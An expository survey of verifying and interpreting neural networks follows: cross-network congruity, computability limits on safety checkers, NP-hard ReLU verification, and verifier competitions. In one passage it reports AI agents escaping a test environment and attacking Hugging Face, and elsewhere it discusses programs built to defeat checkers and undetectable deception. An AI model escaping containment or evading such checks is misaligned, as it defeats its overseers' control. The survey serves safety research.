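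Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list before checking it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate, and the other two look for duplicates without sorting. They turned each algorithm into a network and trained 100 variants of it with different weights and designs, using a method that forced each variant to keep the algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

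Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. Congruity therefore distinguished between networks that accuracy could not tell apart. The intermediate value among the sorting algorithms fits the fact that they share only their first step.

The second test used GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters, on the same name-completion task that He, Wu and colleagues used. Merullo and colleagues had already found the same circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues had found a different circuit in Pythia, which stayed consistent across sizes, although larger models used more components. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

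Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B, which is more than fifteen times as large. Agreement with earlier circuit studies supports this, but two families are a small sample, and models in the same family also share training data and much of their design. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high congruity, which the researchers could not fully explain.

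The formula can also give a high score to two very different sets of implementations. Suppose variants of the first network are 0.1 apart, variants of the second are 1.4 apart, and the two networks are 1 apart. The first network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, and the second never is. The total is 1, so congruity is 1, even though the first set is much more tightly clustered than the second. Detecting this difference requires looking at the two scores separately.

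### Implementations the sample misses

The principle behind congruity refers to every implementation of an algorithm, but the procedure samples only some of them. Altering unimportant components of GPT-2 produces close variants of GPT-2, so the sample leaves out other implementations of the same algorithm, such as networks trained from a different seed, hand-written programs, and models with a new design.

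The calibration test does not remove this concern, because its variants were made differently. They had separately trained weights and ranged from two to six layers. The variants of GPT-2 and Pythia were made by replacing the outputs of unimportant attention heads with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. There were only ten variants of each model.

Sun and Toneva calculate how many variants are enough to estimate how far apart the implementations of an interpretation can be. Suppose C small regions cover the whole set of implementations, and each sample has at least a probability p of landing in any given region. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of estimating the greatest distance accurately, it is enough to take

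(ln C + ln(1/δ)) / p

samples. With 1,000 regions, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,900. If the procedure can never reach one of the regions, p is 0 and the formula gives no sufficient number. More variants of the same kind would make the estimate more precise for the regions the procedure reaches, but would not reveal what lies in the others.

The procedure can also alter a component that matters. Sun and Toneva suggest looking for components that are individually unimportant, but components that back each other up, like the two copies of X, would both pass this test.

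Congruity also depends on the task. On the name task, the procedure can scramble any head that plays no part in choosing a name, even if that head is essential for arithmetic or for refusing a dangerous request. High congruity on names therefore doesn't show whether two models refuse requests in the same way.

Congruity can vary even within one model. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or punctuation mark with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation at the end of sentences, but not for articles or prepositions.

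### Convergence between separately trained networks

Congruity starts from two existing networks. To reuse explanations more widely, researchers need to know how often separately trained networks develop the same parts. *Position* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another seed. The paper calls for more research into how networks develop during training.

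Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this for attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained language models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each smaller one and five of each version of GPT-2 small. Copies of the same configuration differed only in random seed. For each head, they recorded its attention to each word in a set of prompts, then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. A similarity of 1 means the attention patterns are identical.

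In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the differences were larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. In the later layers, unstable heads tended to have more influence than the other heads in their layer. The heads that most need explaining may therefore be the least likely to have a close match in another copy.

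The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was much more stable than the individual heads. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, also made the heads much more stable. Developers can therefore influence how well explanations carry over from one network to another, even through choices that may barely affect performance. But Bali and colleagues compared where heads attend, and two heads that attend to the same words may still pass on different information. He, Wu and colleagues also found that similar parts can form circuits of different sizes in equally accurate networks.

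Evidence from larger and more varied models is also mixed. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design or process different types of data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity tend to rise simply because networks are larger, and corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data.

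After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models still increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. For instance, two models might both place a request for a poison recipe next to other requests about poison. A monitor that flags requests within a certain distance of known dangerous ones could still need a different threshold for each model.

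Other researchers compare individual features. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that when two autoencoders were trained on the same language model with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features could be matched one to one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

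Both autoencoders examined the same model, so the differences came from the method and are not strong evidence against universality. A low match between features from two different models may have the same cause. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that rarely match lie mostly in subspaces that do recur from one run to the next. For example, one can rotate three perpendicular axes so that no new axis has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any old one. None of the axes would count as a match, even though both sets describe the same three-dimensional space.

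*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a similar account of whole networks, arguing that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features, but only up to a rotation. Once researchers have corrected for the rotation, tools that work on activations should then transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights. The evidence so far comes from two very small models, a two-layer model and Pythia-70M.

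Even if this account is right, an explanation of one network does not automatically apply to another. Suppose researchers find a direction in one network that represents dangerous requests and makes the network refuse them. To use it in a second network, they need activations from both networks to work out the rotation. They then have to intervene on the rotated direction in the second network and check that its refusals change as predicted.

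## What computability theory rules out

Tests leave some inputs untried, and an explanation of a network may omit a part that matters later. An assessor might therefore want a procedure that can determine whether any system is safe from its code. Computability theory studies which questions a procedure can always answer, given unlimited time and memory. It rules out such a procedure for arbitrary programs. Whether this matters for AI depends on how closely AI systems resemble arbitrary programs, and on whether a guarantee needs one procedure that works for all of them.

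### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, from a program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do this in every case. Suppose a procedure D could. We could then write a program G that reads the code of any program, uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite of what D predicts. When given its own code, G runs forever if D predicts that it halts, and halts if D predicts that it runs forever. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

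Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every question about the function a program computes, meaning the answer, if any, that the program gives to each input. If some programs compute functions with a certain property and others do not, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its function has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, contrasts such properties with structural ones, such as having at most 100 internal states, which a procedure can check by reading the program.

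To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could decide which programs are safe, and that a program that never answers anything is safe. Choose an unsafe program U. For any program M and input w, write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w and, if M halts, runs U on the original input. There are two cases:

- If M never halts on w, the new program never answers, so it is safe.
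- If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as U, so it is unsafe.

Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program's behavior is safe. For any program M and input w, we could build a new program that runs M on w without producing output and then, if M halts, behaves like a known unsafe program U. If running forever without output counts as safe, the new program is unsafe exactly when M halts on w. The checker could then be used to decide whether M halts on w, which no procedure can do for every program and input. If running forever without output counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of U.

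### The argument against a general safety checker

An argument from Rice's theorem to AI safety needs four premises:

- Whether a system is safe depends only on the function it computes.
- Some systems are safe and others are not.
- The system to be checked could be any program.
- One procedure must always finish with the right verdict.

Gumbau Mezquita defends the first premise by arguing that safety concerns what a system does, whatever its source code looks like. An agent can also do harm without giving an answer, for example by deleting a file. Pérez-Acle covers this case by proving a similar result for anything an observer can see a program do. But an assessor can sometimes answer an easier question by reading the code. For example, a program that contains no instruction for deleting files never deletes one. Checking for the instruction will, however, reject safe programs that contain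 it but never reach it.

The premise that only some systems are safe usually holds, but designers can make it false. If the machine blocks every attempt to delete a file, every program that runs on it is safe in this respect, so nobody needs to check which programs are safe.

### Finite systems

A network with fixed weights is more restricted than an arbitrary program. If its inputs have limited length and precision, it has finitely many possible inputs, and a single pass through the network always ends after a known number of steps. A procedure could therefore, in principle, try every input.

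A machine with a fixed memory of m bits has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. If it receives no further input, it must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>m</sup> steps and then repeat itself forever, so running it for that long shows everything it will ever do. This check is impractical for all but very small memories, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

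Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system is decidable. He argues, against a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues, that a useful guarantee must cover every possible finite hardware configuration. He applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. An assessor with one safety requirement may still be able to prove it, because the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every statement.

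Pérez-Acle's result on time limits is a more serious problem for finite systems. Suppose programs may run for at most T steps, and a checker must predict whether a program will do something forbidden in that time. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, does the forbidden thing if the checker predicts it won't, and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the prediction, the prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about T steps on some programs, which is no faster than running them.

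Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it. Only the checker that simulated all T steps was right. Ordinary programs were much easier to check. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These random programs are nothing like AI agents, though, and an assessor who suspects that someone has optimised a system against the checker cannot rely on how well it does on average.

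### Agents with memory and tools

An agent is a model that runs repeatedly, stores notes or files, and uses tools such as a code interpreter. If its memory and running time are unlimited, it can carry out any computation, so the premise about arbitrary programs is relevant again.

Even a tiny network can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of symbols, if the network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how to build such a network for any Turing machine, with only four units per layer. The network stores the tape as the digits of a base-4 number, using 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1, so the tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133. Multiplying by 4 shifts the digits one place left, which has the same effect as moving along the tape. No procedure can therefore decide, for every such network, whether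 its repeated runs will ever reach a given set of outputs.

This construction needs exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. A 16-bit number can hold at most eight base-4 digits, so a network that uses such numbers has finitely many states. An agent can avoid this limit by storing the tape in files. Disks are also finite, but they have far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

Rice's theorem does not prevent someone from settling the question for a single program, and an agent that can carry out any computation is a single program. Suppose an agent runs any code that users submit. No procedure can decide for every submission whether it will eventually delete a file. But it is easy to tell that some user could make the agent delete a file, because a user could submit code that deletes one. Similarly, it is easy to tell that an agent whose only tool is a calculator cannot delete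 files, whatever it computes.

### Checkers that may abstain

The last premise requires a verdict on every program. A verification method is sound if it never asserts a false property, and complete if it proves every true property of the kind it handles. Rice's theorem rules out a method that is both sound and complete for arbitrary programs, but a checker can be sound if it may abstain on some programs. Pérez-Acle cites a checker for extensions to an operating system's core, which admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. In proof-carrying code, another approach, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the checker only has to verify the proof.

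Every sound checker of this kind fails to approve some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the checker would approve an unsafe program, which a sound checker never does. So no such evidence exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. This argument is a proof of the program's safety, so a second checker could approve the program. The second checker would fail to approve another safe program, constructed in the same way.

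A simple checker may also reject many ordinary systems that are safe. Pérez-Acle listed every system of a simple type with three, four or five states. A rule that rejected any system containing a forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state systems but only 47.3% of the safe five-state systems. These systems are small enough to classify exactly, so the wrong rejections come from the crudeness of the rule rather than from undecidability.

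### Checking whether a system fits a description

Rice's theorem also applies to checking whether a program fits a behavioural description. Fitting the description is a property of the function the program computes, so unless every program fits or none does, no procedure can decide for every program whether it fits.

For example, the entailment step is trivial for the description "returns the sum of any two whole numbers", which entails that the program returns 4 when given 2 and 2, and that the order of the inputs does not matter. But a program could, when given a and b, run another program M for a + b steps, then return the correct sum if M has not halted and 0 if it has. This program fits the description if and only if M never halts, so no procedure can complete the conformity step for every M.

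The label "AGI" has the same problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formally defines artificial general intelligence and proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether the agent meets the definition. A guarantee about every system that meets this definition could therefore be valid even though there is no general method for determining which systems it covers.

If the description is the program's complete code, checking conformity is easy because a checker only has to compare two texts, but the entailment step becomes hard. A procedure that could always find a description that settles whether a program is safe, and then complete both steps, would decide safety for every program.

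Both steps can be easy for a restricted class of programs, even an infinite one. Pérez-Acle considers programs with exactly two instructions, which load a number and return it. A checker can recognise this form from the program's text, and a short proof shows that no such program does anything forbidden, whichever number it loads. The description therefore guarantees this for infinitely many implementations.

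### Why failure is easier to prove than safety

A finite record of the run up to the forbidden operation is enough to prove a violation, but a record without a forbidden operation doesn't show whether the next step will be forbidden.

Pérez-Acle illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. It passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

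A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also prove that the program is safe, so a finite proof can sometimes establish safety over an unlimited future. But no sound proof system can prove the safety of every safe program. If one could, a checker could search for a proof of safety while running the program. It would eventually find either a proof or a violation, and could therefore decide whether any given program is safe, which no procedure can do.

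Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that AI cannot remove this asymmetry by proposing better candidates for a checker to test. A better proposer finds more violations within a given budget, and each one is genuine. But if no procedure can decide which programs have a violation, any search that always stops will fail to find a violation in infinitely many programs that have one.

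Kang and Kim apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but those tests could not show that it was secure. The agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and each successful attack was a finite witness that the environment was insecure.

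Whether a finite record can prove compliance or failure depends on the requirement. No finite record can prove that a program meets or violates "Every request eventually gets an answer", because the next request may go unanswered and a late answer may still arrive. Adding a deadline makes failure provable. Pérez-Acle advises people who write requirements to make compliance depend on something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, so that a finite record can prove that a program complied.

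### What NP-completeness means in practice

A procedure that can always answer a question may still take too long to do so. Many networks, like the small parity network, use ReLU units, which output max(0, x). Suppose an assessor uses linear inequalities to specify a range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs for such a network. Deciding whether any input in the range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues trace the problem's hardness to 2017 work by Guy Katz and colleagues.

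NP-completeness means that a violation is quick to check, by running the network on the input that causes it, but finding one is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

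The problem is hard because networks can evaluate logical formulas. If a and b are each 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Together, these operations can evaluate any formula made from "and", "or" and "not". To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, one can give the network an extra output for each input x, x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The network can then output 1 for the formula and 0 for all the extra outputs exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

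Confirming that a network has no violation is coNP-complete. No known method provides a short, quickly checkable proof for every network that has none, so a version of the asymmetry between proving failure and proving safety remains even when everything is finite.

Bournez and colleagues show that the worst case can occur even in networks with only four units per layer. Repeated runs can make the problem harder still. Suppose the question includes a limit on the number of runs, written in binary. A 30-digit limit can allow about a billion runs. This version of the problem is NEXP-complete, so no fast method can solve every case.

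These results don't determine how long it takes to verify a particular trained network, and verification tools do work on some real networks. Each ReLU unit is either off, outputting 0, or on, passing its input through unchanged. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of states. Over a small range of inputs, most units may never switch. If only 20 units out of 1,000 can switch, there are at most about a million combinations instead of 2<sup>1,000</sup>. Bournez and colleagues say that the number of units that can switch determines how much computation exact solvers need in practice, and that their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

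### The impossibility papers of 2026

Several papers published in 2026 draw broad conclusions about AI safety from results of this kind. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. He also cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues about idealised versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It shows that verifying even simple properties of these networks takes, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

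*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify all sufficiently complex cases of compliant behaviour. The complexity of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that a sound formal system cannot prove statements of the form "x complies and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. But a verifier only has to prove that x complies. If the policy is that the last bit must be 0, a verifier can certify any compliant string, however complex, by checking its last bit.

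Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into another, and proves that, for certain rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether its safety status will change. His own example contradicts his inference that nobody could decide this even for programs already known to be safe. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule turns every program into one that answers at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so the correct prediction for a program known to be safe is always that its status will change.

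His conclusion does hold under a different assumption. The theorem assumes that a program that does nothing is unsafe, but under ordinary prohibitions such a program is safe. Suppose instead that doing nothing is safe and stays safe under the rule, but the rule makes some other safe program S unsafe. Suppose also that the rule's result depends only on what a program does. Then take a program that silently runs M and behaves like S if M halts. This program is safe whether or not M halts, but the rule makes it unsafe if and only if M halts.

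A certificate can last even if the system never stops changing what it computes, although Gumbau Mezquita goes on to argue otherwise. For example, a program can print 1, then rewrite itself to print 2, then 3, and so on forever, and it is still easy to prove that it never deletes a file.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about whether a system will always keep its goal. Their proof covers any class that contains, for every program, a system that simulates the program and switches goals if the program halts. They conclude that complete certification in advance is impossible and that overseers must check systems while they run. The proof rules out any single procedure that works for the whole class, but a developer may still be able to prove that a particular system never switches. Checking a system while it runs is a sensible precaution when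 no such proof exists.

Some other limits, such as the one in Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests, come from missing information, so more computing power would not remove them. Li, Liu and colleagues compare this kind of problem to checking a bibliography, since nobody can tell from a paper alone whether a work it cites exists. Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, models that behave differently can be indistinguishable to any checker with realistic computing power.

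Großmann concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, though he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives may be achievable under restricted conditions. The computability results support the first claim if "guarantee" means a single method that works for every system. They do not rule out proving alignment for one system, or for a class of systems that share a checkable form.

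## Proofs about single networks and about families of networks

Programs called verifiers search for proofs about particular neural networks. The user gives the verifier a network, a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. The verifier tries either to prove that all inputs within these ranges produce outputs that meet the condition, or to find inputs that do not.

### Bounding a network's outputs

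A range usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate limits on what the network can output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value of each input. It then works layer by layer to the output, calculating the lowest and highest value each unit could have, given the limits on the units that feed into it.

The result can depend on how the network is built. Two networks, for example, both compute y = x when x is between 0 and 1:

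- The one-unit network computes y = ReLU(x).
- The two-unit network computes y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x).

For the one-unit network, the method gives limits of 0 and 1, which are exact. In the two-unit network, ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. These limits allow a difference as low as 0 − 1 = −1 and as high as 2 − 0 = 2. The method therefore proves "y is at least 0" for the one-unit network but not for the two-unit network, even though both networks give the same output for every x in the range.

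An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in one unit and 1 in the other. The method doesn't rule this out, because it tracks the limits on each unit but not the relationship between units. The method is sound, since the true output always lies within the limits, but it is incomplete. "y is at least 0" concerns only behaviour, so it is true of both networks or of neither. Whether an incomplete method can prove it also depends on the implementation.

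A verifier can fix this by keeping a formula for each unit's output. When x is between 0 and 1, both units are always on, so they output exactly 2x and x. Their difference is 2x − x = x, which lies between 0 and 1.

This is harder when a unit can switch off. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, both networks compute ReLU(x), and the verifier can only enclose each unit between straight lines. On this range, ReLU(2x) is never below x/2, and ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2. So y is at least

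x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −1/2

This is better than the interval method's limit of −1, and no other pair of straight lines does better, but it still doesn't prove that y is at least 0.

Splitting the problem into cases completes the proof. If x is 0 or less, both units are off and y is 0. If x is above 0, both units are on and y equals x. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how verifiers automate this with a search called branch and bound. The verifier picks a unit that can switch, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates new limits for each. It drops the cases the limits settle and splits the others again. The choice of unit to split first can greatly affect the running time. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, the search would settle any question about a ReLU network if linear inequalities define the input range and the condition.

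A verifier can also split the range of inputs, though this does not always complete the proof. With intervals alone, cutting the range from 0 to 1 in half raises the two-unit network's lower limit on y from −1 to −0.5. Halving the piece next to 0 raises it to −0.25. Ten halvings prove that y is at least −0.001, but no number of halvings proves that y is at least 0.

### Identical behaviour, harder proofs

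A network's implementation also affects how many cases a branch-and-bound verifier has to consider. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) describes a way to rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

In their example, x<sub>1</sub> is between 1 and 4, x<sub>2</sub> is between 1 and 2, and one unit computes ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + 1). The sum inside the brackets is always between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on and needs no splitting. They replace it with three units:

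- a = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 3.5)
- b = ReLU(3.5 − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)
- c = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

The difference a − b always equals x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 3.5, so c gives the same result as the original unit. But a and b can both switch within the range, which raises the number of units that can switch from two to four and the number of possible cases from 4 to 16.

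Rewriting networks that classify handwritten digits in this way made verifiers more than five times slower on average. For some larger image networks, verifiers could not solve problems in 1,200 seconds that had taken less than 120 seconds before the rewriting. The rewritten networks behave exactly like the originals, so the answers to these problems had not changed.

Developers can also choose an implementation that is easy to verify. A classic result shows that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical work that extends it to networks whose properties the interval method can prove. However, the construction probably needs a network whose size grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. In practice, developers add a penalty during training that favours networks with tight bounds, though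 this can reduce accuracy.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

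The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These examples show the kinds of property involved:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controlled system is stable within a region of states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
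| Power grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings break the grid's limits by no more than a set amount |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct when chosen pixels change slightly |

The 94% is not a verifier's chance of success on an arbitrary network, because participants chose the main track's problems by vote, and some proposers had sized the input ranges to make their problems challenging but feasible. The largest network appeared in only 18 problems.

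Many of these properties concern small changes to one particular picture, so a proof covers every slightly altered version of that picture but no other picture. One of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks, all trained to be easy to verify. One network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. The verifier proved that the label would stay correct under changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0% of them, and ran out of time on 6.6%. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved that the label would stay correct under changes of that size for only 35.5%.

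Other properties cover every state a system can be in. In one set of problems, the verifier has to prove that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits from every starting state in a bounded region. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and up to six inputs.

Ladner and colleagues describe no problem that involves verifying a language model. The closest set of problems, safeNLP, uses a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then uses those numbers to put the sentence in one of two classes. The verifier checks only this small network, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

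A verifier can also fail to match its description, because even if its method is sound in theory, the program may contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample when one was required. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Another tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that reports counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers wrote it with the AI coding tool Claude Code over two months, had none listed.

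For most problems, nobody knows the right answer, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. The organisers therefore include 100 problems built from logical formulas whose answers they know, and another set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Eventually, they want verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, although rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic can still invalidate a correct proof.

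### Properties without a formal specification

A verifier needs the property to be stated as a condition on numbers. Engineers have already written down such conditions for the power grid predictor, as limits on voltages, power flows and generators, but "the model does not deceive its users" has no such definition.

Deceiving someone means, roughly, trying to make them believe something you think is false. Whether a system's sentence is deceptive therefore depends on what the system represents as true and what effect it is aiming for, and the text contains neither. "The backup is complete" could be a true report, an honest mistake or a lie. A list of forbidden sentences would block honest uses of those sentences and miss any lies not on the list.

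A specification could refer to the network's internals, for example by forbidding the network to assert a statement when a certain unit marks that statement as false. This would be precise enough for a verifier to check. But someone would have to show that the unit represents whether the network treats a statement as true, and the evidence from interchange interventions often fits several explanations. The proof would be about the unit, so it would apply to deception only if that interpretation of the unit were right.

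The safeNLP problems show how an ordinary requirement can be replaced with a formal one. One concern behind them is that chatbots should say they are not human when asked. For each sentence in the relevant class, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning, converted them into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier has to prove that the classifier puts every point in the box into the right class. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or what the chatbot will answer once the classifier has recognised the question.

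In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI to address this problem. Its three parts are a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. The framework does not require a definition of deception if the specification can instead rule out the harm that deception would cause.

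Critics of this approach, such as Andrew Dickson, objected that a proof applies to the model of the world, not to the world itself. They doubted that anyone could model threats involving people, biology or whole societies accurately enough, or measure enough of the starting conditions. The proof might then be correct, but the harm could still occur in a way the model leaves out.

Both positions fit the power grid example. The grid has usable specifications, which supports the hope for formal guarantees in some well-understood fields. But the people who proposed the problem say that the changes in electricity demand it covers do not exactly match physical laws. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of users do with its answers. A proof relative to a world model can still be useful, because it lists the assumptions to check.

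### Proofs based on a mechanism

Verifiers like those in VNN-COMP mostly use a network's design and weights, without an account of how the network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an account could shorten proofs. Their proofs give a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs, not just those near one example.

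Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers studied one network in detail and found that its attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower whole number. The head then copied the numbers to the output in proportion to these weights, so the largest usually won. Measurements on the other 150 networks were consistent with this explanation.

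There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues compared it with 101 shorter strategies, which save work by using some part of the explanation. A selection shows the trade-off:

| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
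|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention calculation and the direct path from input to output further | 2 million | 28.3% |

The strategy with 34 million operations relies on a theorem about networks of this design. For the input 5, 9, 30, 12, the theorem uses simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 30, and the last number, 12, and fill the other places from the same four numbers, with at most three different numbers in all. Two examples are 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. If the network outputs 30 for every such input, it must also output 30 for the original. The strategy also assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers, although the explanation suggests that the order hardly matters.

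The shorter strategies can make the same error that the interval method made on the two-unit network. They find the lowest value of two terms separately, even if both depend on the same variable and cannot reach their lowest values at the same time. To reduce this error, Gross and colleagues take the part of one term that depends on the shared variable and add it to the other term before finding the lowest values. Without this step, the average accuracy proved by the 70.2% strategy falls to 34.9%.

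A wrong explanation can pass an interchange intervention test, but in these proofs it can only make the limit weaker, never false, because the proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves in the most harmful way possible. In networks that matched a simplified account of the attention head more closely, strategies of the same length tended to prove a higher accuracy. But a high limit doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, since trying every input gives the best limit without any explanation.

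### Unexplained errors that add up

Assuming the worst greatly weakens a proof when a network has many parts that nobody can explain. The head's attention depends on a product of four tables of weights, and replacing this product with a much simpler table causes only a small error. Simplifying each of the four tables separately saves more work, but Gross and colleagues then had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst way. This made their limit on the total error many times larger than the real error, so the resulting proof gave no useful guarantee about accuracy.

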